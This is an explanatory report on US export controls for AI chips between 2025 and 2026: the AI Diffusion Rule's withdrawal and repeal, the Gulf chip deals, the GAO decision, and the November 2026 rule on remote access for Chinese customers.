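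Chinese companies could still use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power in other countries. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) said that sellers might need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center operator that would train AI models for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Operators might also need a license to start using their existing chips for such training, and Americans might need one to provide services for it.

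The license requirement applied only if the supplier also knew that the model would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. ByteDance's data center leases in Malaysia therefore did not become illegal just because ByteDance was Chinese. Morrison Foerster advised companies to treat training for a Chinese customer as a red flag and then investigate what the model was for. BIS also said it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule.

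The press release described the policy statement as a warning about "training and inference" (inference means running a trained model), but the statement covers only training.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains 11 new red flags. Some suggest crude fraud, such as a large order from a residential address or a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling. Others would also apply to legitimate businesses. One is a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, which describes most new AI companies and Humain, the state-owned Saudi company to which Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 chips on the day BIS issued the guidance. A red flag doesn't prohibit a sale, but the seller has to resolve it first.

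BIS asked sellers to look more closely at data centers of 10 megawatts or more and recommended site visits or independent audits. It also wanted cloud providers to attest that they were not giving Chinese companies access to chips for training models.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips most countries could accumulate, regardless of what was known about their use. The guidance set no limits and relied on sellers to notice suspicious customers, even though sellers earned money only if the sale went ahead. None of the documents dealt with model weights. Baker McKenzie concluded that the control on weights was effectively gone, while Morrison Foerster thought it might return in another form.

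### What the Gulf deals promised

President Trump was touring the Gulf that week. In Riyadh on 13 May, Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced the sale of 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The chips, from Nvidia's newest Blackwell generation, were the first phase of the deal. Nvidia expected Humain to build up to 500 megawatts of data centers with several hundred thousand chips over five years. AMD signed a separate $10 billion agreement covering another 500 megawatts, Fortune (2025) reported.

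Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, ten times the size of Nvidia's project with Humain. Its first phase was to be 1 gigawatt. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. The first project was Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data center involving G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. The partners promised the first 200 megawatts in 2026, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*.

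The Commerce Department did not say in its announcement how many chips were involved. Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* cites sources who said a draft agreement allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year at least through 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 would receive 100,000 a year and American companies the rest. G42 would have to build a similar data center in the United States for every one it built in the UAE.

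Commerce Secretary Lutnick promised "strong security guarantees". The two governments would tighten checks on customers, and they reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. These commitments were much less specific than the withdrawn rule, which had required measures such as outside audits and windowless server rooms. Freifeld's sources said a working group would later settle the security requirements and define "advanced chip".

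### What Commerce licensed, and what arrived

The Gulf deals progressed more slowly than the announcements suggested. Before the deals, Microsoft had installed more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration, according to Fortune (2025). G42 received none of the first licenses under the new agreement, which came in October 2025 and covered only data centers run by American companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

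On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Humain announced much larger plans during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington that week, Fortune (2025) reported, including putting 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh with Amazon and building a 500-megawatt data center for Elon Musk's company xAI.

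In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more were on the way, but he did not say how many. He expected the first 200 megawatts of the campus "very soon", according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. The builders had earlier aimed for the third quarter of 2026, The National (2025) reported. The embassy's website gives a figure of 500 megawatts for 2026.

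In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring individual licenses for some buyers in the UAE. The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets three sets of recipients import advanced chips without a license:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, though not state-owned companies.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
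- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027. If the two have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep this status.

The rule sets no maximum number of chips for these recipients. Other UAE companies still need a license, or can ask Commerce to add them to the list, and Commerce must decide within 30 days. BIS attributed the change to the UAE's military cooperation against Iran and its efforts to prevent diversion. The UAE had been in Tier 2 under the AI Diffusion Rule, but the listed companies now have access at least as easy as a Tier 1 buyer would have had.

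### How the volumes compare with the withdrawn rule

The rule's national allocation for 2025 to 2027 equaled about 50,000 H100s. Nvidia's best Blackwell chip of early 2025 had a TPP of at least 36,000, or 2.3 H100s. At that rate the Gulf figures look like this:

| Quantity | Blackwell chips | In H100s, at least | Multiple of the national allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's first phase | 18,000 | 41,000 | 0.8 |
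| November 2025 approval, for each company | 35,000 | 80,000 | 1.6 |
| G42's share of the draft UAE deal, 2025–2027 | 300,000 | 680,000 | 14 |
| Whole draft UAE deal, 2025–2027 | 1.5 million | 3.4 million | 68 |

Freifeld reported that G42's share would be three or four times what the UAE could have had under the rule. One year of G42's purchases would be close to that multiple, but three years' purchases would be about 14 times the allocation.

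The allocation applied only to buyers without validated status, so the deal can also be compared with the limits for validated companies. As a national validated end user, G42 could have held the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by 2027, and its share of the draft deal was roughly double that. The American companies' share departed further from the rule, which would have let them put no more than 7% of their computing power in the UAE. To place 1.2 million Blackwell chips there within that limit, they would have needed to own the equivalent of about 39 million H100s worldwide.

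By the end of 2025, Commerce had approved only about a third of G42's share for one year under the draft, though that was still more than the whole country's basic allocation.

### Diversion

The Gulf deals drew more criticism than the withdrawal itself, and the most common objection was that the chips might end up serving China. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said in a floor speech that week that nobody had explained how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote on X that Beijing could exploit new chip deals made before there was a replacement rule, and he wanted safeguards first. He had raised concerns about G42 the year before. Some officials apparently shared these doubts, since one of Freifeld's sources described growing opposition to the UAE deal within the US government.

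David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought the fear of smuggling was exaggerated. At a conference in Washington in June 2025, he argued that people talked about AI chips as if they would fit in a briefcase, when they came in eight-foot, two-ton server racks. He said an inspector could visit a data center and count them.

This is a good answer for a few large, known sites such as the Abu Dhabi campus, but a weaker one for chips scattered among small buyers. It doesn't address remote access, because an inspector can't learn who is renting the racks by counting them. BIS had warned about remote access in its guidance a month earlier.

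G42 later offered a partial solution. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, it is piloting a system that uses cryptography to track the work on its clusters and lets American officials check who is using them. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the system provided "an unprecedented level of transparency" and that G42 had taken these steps voluntarily. If the system works as described, it would give Washington better information about remote users than the twice-yearly chip reports that the AI Diffusion Rule required.

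### Leverage and computing power abroad

Moolenaar's complaint about the missing rule was partly about leverage. The AI Diffusion Rule had offered every Tier 2 company the same terms: more chips in return for meeting published security standards. After the withdrawal, Poland and Malaysia could buy chips freely without accepting such terms. Washington kept its leverage over the Gulf states only because the older license requirement still applied to them, and it used some of that leverage to obtain investment. Fortune reported that the UAE's access to chips was tied to a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

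Sacks saw the caps as the greater threat to American influence. In Riyadh on 13 May, he said the US had never meant its chip controls to apply to friends and strategic partners, and he repeatedly argued that countries denied American technology would buy China's. This was weak as a claim about 2025, because Huawei had few chips to spare and the guidance BIS issued on the day of his speech made switching even harder.

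The size of the Abu Dhabi campus also raised the worry that the most advanced AI would no longer be concentrated in the United States. Lennart Heim, who studied computing power at the research organization RAND, estimated that the campus's 5 gigawatts could run 2.5 million of Nvidia's top chips and said the project was larger than any other AI project announced by then. Freifeld wrote that the Gulf could become a third center of AI power beside the US and China. Anthropic had warned in April that American data centers would move abroad without the caps.

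The administration replied that American companies would run most of the computing power and that the UAE would pay for as much capacity in the US as it built at home. BIS repeated the point about matching investment in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Such investment would help if money were the main constraint on American data centers, but it would not relieve the chip shortage Anthropic had described.

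### Support for the new approach

Other lawmakers and analysts were relieved. Senator Ricketts, who had called the rule unworkable in April, welcomed its withdrawal. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *Foreign Policy* in July 2025 that Gulf data centers tied to American companies would help the US spread its technology faster than China could. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), he described the November approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy".

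Brett McGurk, who had coordinated Middle East policy in the Biden White House, also voiced support. He said he didn't know how the US could win the AI race without partners that had so much capital and energy. By then he was advising Cisco, one of the companies building Stargate UAE.

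## From non-enforcement to formal repeal, June 2025 to November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule remained law for eighteen months after BIS stopped enforcing it. A distributor that sold 2,000 H100s to a Polish company in the summer of 2025 without a license broke the regulations as written, because the order exceeded the yearly limit of about 1,700 for small orders. The distributor's only protection was the press release in which BIS said it would not enforce the rule.

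### The GAO decision

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the rescission was a rule that Commerce had to send to Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to submit every new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove it through a special procedure.

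On 12 May 2026, GAO issued decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), which treated the May 2025 press release as two separate actions.

The web version of the Commerce Department's press release said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule, while a PDF dated a day earlier said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that it had only begun the process, and that the rule would stay in the regulations until the rescission was final. GAO knew of no formal step that Commerce had taken since, so it had no final rescission to review.

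The other action was the instruction not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO considered the instruction final because Commerce had not asked for comments on it or presented it as a draft. The instruction also met the legal definition of a rule, because it was an agency's statement of policy that applied to everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered and governed their future dealings.

Commerce objected that, under a test used by the federal appeals court in Washington, an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when a private party can sue, and that it does not determine what Congress may review.

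Commerce also argued that it was only deciding how to use its enforcement powers. The act exempts internal procedures that don't substantially affect outsiders, and GAO had applied this exemption in 2018 to a Justice Department order to prosecute everyone who crossed the border illegally. GAO considered that case different because the order did not change migrants' legal obligations, whereas Commerce had suspended an entire set of licensing and reporting duties. Commerce had also told GAO that the suspension would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

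The distinction is narrow. GAO had accepted a twelve-month period in which the Education Department did not penalize borrowers for missing student loan payments, but those borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. The AI Diffusion Rule's text was also unchanged, but Commerce was acting as if the rule no longer existed.

GAO concluded that Commerce had to submit the press release to Congress before it could take effect, but GAO could not force Commerce to do so. To overturn the policy, Congress would have had to pass a resolution, which President Trump would probably have vetoed.

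The decision confirmed to exporters that the non-enforcement policy had a weak legal basis. A later administration could have withdrawn the policy and investigated past sales. The risk of penalties was probably small, because exporters would have had a good defense: BIS had publicly told its officials not to enforce the rule. The rule had also created license exceptions, and exporters that wanted to use them could not be sure which ones BIS still recognized.

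### The draft replacement

Before GAO decided, Commerce had drafted a replacement, sent it to other agencies for review in February 2026, and withdrawn it on 13 March. Commerce never published the draft, so details of its contents come from press reports.

The draft's conditions reportedly depended on the number of chips in a project, with thresholds at about 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000. The smallest projects would have been the easiest to get approved. For the largest, US officials were considering requiring security guarantees or investment in American AI data centers as a condition of approval.

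Conditions based on size differed from the AI Diffusion Rule, which had let a Japanese company buy 150,000 chips without a license while a Polish company competed for a share of 50,000. They would have answered Poland's complaint about its place in Tier 2. They might also have created new complaints, because a very large project in Japan could have faced demands that it would have avoided under Tier 1 status.

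The investment condition resembled the UAE's promise to match its domestic data centers with equal capacity in the United States. Few other governments could have afforded a similar deal, but most would not have wanted as many as 200,000 chips.

### Chinese companies outside China

Non-enforcement had also created doubt about the license requirement, in effect since November 2023, for sales to Chinese companies outside China. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into a new worldwide one. BIS then stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement without explaining how this affected the older one.

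On one reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could now buy those chips without a license, because BIS had promised not to enforce the only provision that still required one. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* said the May 2025 announcement had "created the opening" and that it was unclear how many chips had been exported in the following year.

BIS rejected this reading on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It argued that it had suspended only the requirements that the AI Diffusion Rule added, and that the license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries dated from 2023 and had applied throughout. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) accepted that the 2023 requirement remained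 in force, but said that the rollback had made this unclear.

BIS had the better argument about what it had intended. Baker McKenzie had told clients in 2025 that sales to companies with Chinese parents still needed a license, so careful exporters could have reached the same conclusion. But BIS had done little to make this clear. It was now enforcing one part of a provision and ignoring the rest, a distinction its May 2025 press release had not mentioned. Less than three weeks before the guidance, GAO had described the policy as a "blanket" one.

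Under the guidance, legitimate data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had "until further notice". This spared companies that had relied on the looser reading, for the time being. It also meant that any chips Chinese subsidiaries had bought during the year could stay in use.

### The timing of the November 2026 rule

The guidance dealt with Chinese companies that bought chips. These companies could still rent chips through the cloud, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing power was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In November 2026, BIS restricted such rentals and repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document.

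BIS announced the new rule in a press release dated 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Unusually, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Like the Biden rule, it is an interim final rule, and comments are due by 19 January 2027.

The announcement came days after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) linked his departure to reports that covered, among other things, his relationship with a business associate, Alice Huang of the Chinese company Megaspeed. She had reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and some of the chips may have reached China.

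*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may explain why Commerce acted that week, but it probably doesn't explain the rule's contents. The rule runs to 132 pages, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described it as overdue before its release.

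### What BIS removed and kept

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended the worldwide license requirement for chips. It also removed several license exceptions and entry 4E091, the control on closed model weights. It restored to the regulations the pre-2025 license requirements for China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and other listed countries.

Two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is the exception for companies that need chips to develop or manufacture AI hardware. The other gives the US worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. BIS needed that jurisdiction for its new controls because factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips and could otherwise have shipped many of them to Brazil or Malaysia without coming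 under the EAR.

The repeal settled the rule's future, which GAO had left open, but it did not clearly settle the status of sales made between May 2025 and November 2026. A repeal normally changes the law only from the day it takes effect.

### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

The new control on remote access applies to the chips rather than to the cloud service. A seller needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those places. BIS will consider applications case by case.

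"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s, or at most about 330 of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips of early 2025. This is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary Tier 2 buyer import each year without a license. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the old threshold for controlled models, so the limit covers far more than training the largest models. BIS said it was also concerned about companies running advanced models, which takes fewer chips than training them.

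An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several connected buildings, because the rule counts data centers together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, which would be enough for many smaller jobs. But a single large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites would probably bring them under the combined limit.

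The control also covers later changes in use. If a data center in Johor bought its chips for Malaysian customers and later wanted to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company, it would need a license first. Data centers that already served such customers above the limit must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. ByteDance could presumably keep using rented chips in Malaysia to select TikTok videos, but training a general-purpose language model on them would require a license. The same chips can do both jobs, so the operator will need to know what its customer is running. Sellers and operators must also investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

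The control applies to chips that leave the United States, or that are transferred or put to a new use within another country. It does not appear to cover Chinese companies that rent chips in American data centers.

Morrison Foerster called some of the rule's statements about the past "contestable". BIS had taken a position on the legality of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, although it had told the industry for years that its regulations did not cover cloud computing.

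### Licenses for five more countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of what BIS called a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the transactions. Microsoft can thus equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian or German competitor can't. This gives American cloud companies a clearer advantage in these countries than they had under the AI Diffusion Rule, which treated German and American companies alike in many respects.

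The exclusion makes some sense as a measure against diversion, because the US government can investigate and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. It helps less against remote access, since an American operator can also have Chinese customers, so the separate control on data centers still matters in these five countries.

Commerce had criticized the Biden rule for "downgrading" dozens of countries, and the new rule singles out five of them. Commerce also warns in the new rule that it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion by restricting imports from their countries or "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime".

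The rule also tightens controls on chip factories. When a factory makes an advanced chip for a designer that BIS has not approved, BIS presumes that the chip is meant for AI data centers and needs a license. The factory can rebut this with evidence about the chip, but the rule removes some of the ways to do so for designers from countries that need a license for AI chips. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to obtain powerful chips from a foreign factory by describing them as something else.

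### Reactions

John Moolenaar, who had asked for safeguards on chip deals in May 2025, welcomed the rule on the day of its release. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), he called it an important step and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Under the rule, however, BIS can still license chips for data centers with Chinese customers. Moolenaar did not mention the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule.

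Morrison Foerster expected major effects on many industries, some from changes that companies had not anticipated. The firm urged companies to comment on the limit of 12 million TPP and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. It also advised operators to consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese companies from the rest.

### The two rules compared

The November 2026 rule replaces the AI Diffusion Rule's national caps with controls aimed at Chinese customers and at countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

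| Subject | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for close allies, such as Japan | License requirement, with an uncapped exception for companies based in Tier 1 | No general license requirement |
| Chips for Poland | About 1,700 H100s a year per buyer without a license; about 50,000 through individual licenses by 2027; more for validated companies | No general license requirement and no cap |
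| Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Same terms as Poland | License required, except for US-headquartered companies whose suppliers report the sales |
| Chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | License required | License required |
| Computing power rented to Chinese companies abroad | Limited mainly through conditions on approved buyers and on model training | License required above 12 million TPP, except for recommender systems |
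| American cloud companies abroad | With universal status, at most 25% of their computing power outside Tier 1 and 7% in any one Tier 2 country | No such percentage limits |
| Closed model weights | License required for models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more | Control removed |
| Foreign-made chips that depend on US technology | Covered worldwide | Covered worldwide |

The change removes nearly every obstacle for a Polish company that wants 100,000 H100s for its own use. But a Malaysian company that wants 1,000 is worse off than under the Biden rule, which would have let it buy them without a license.
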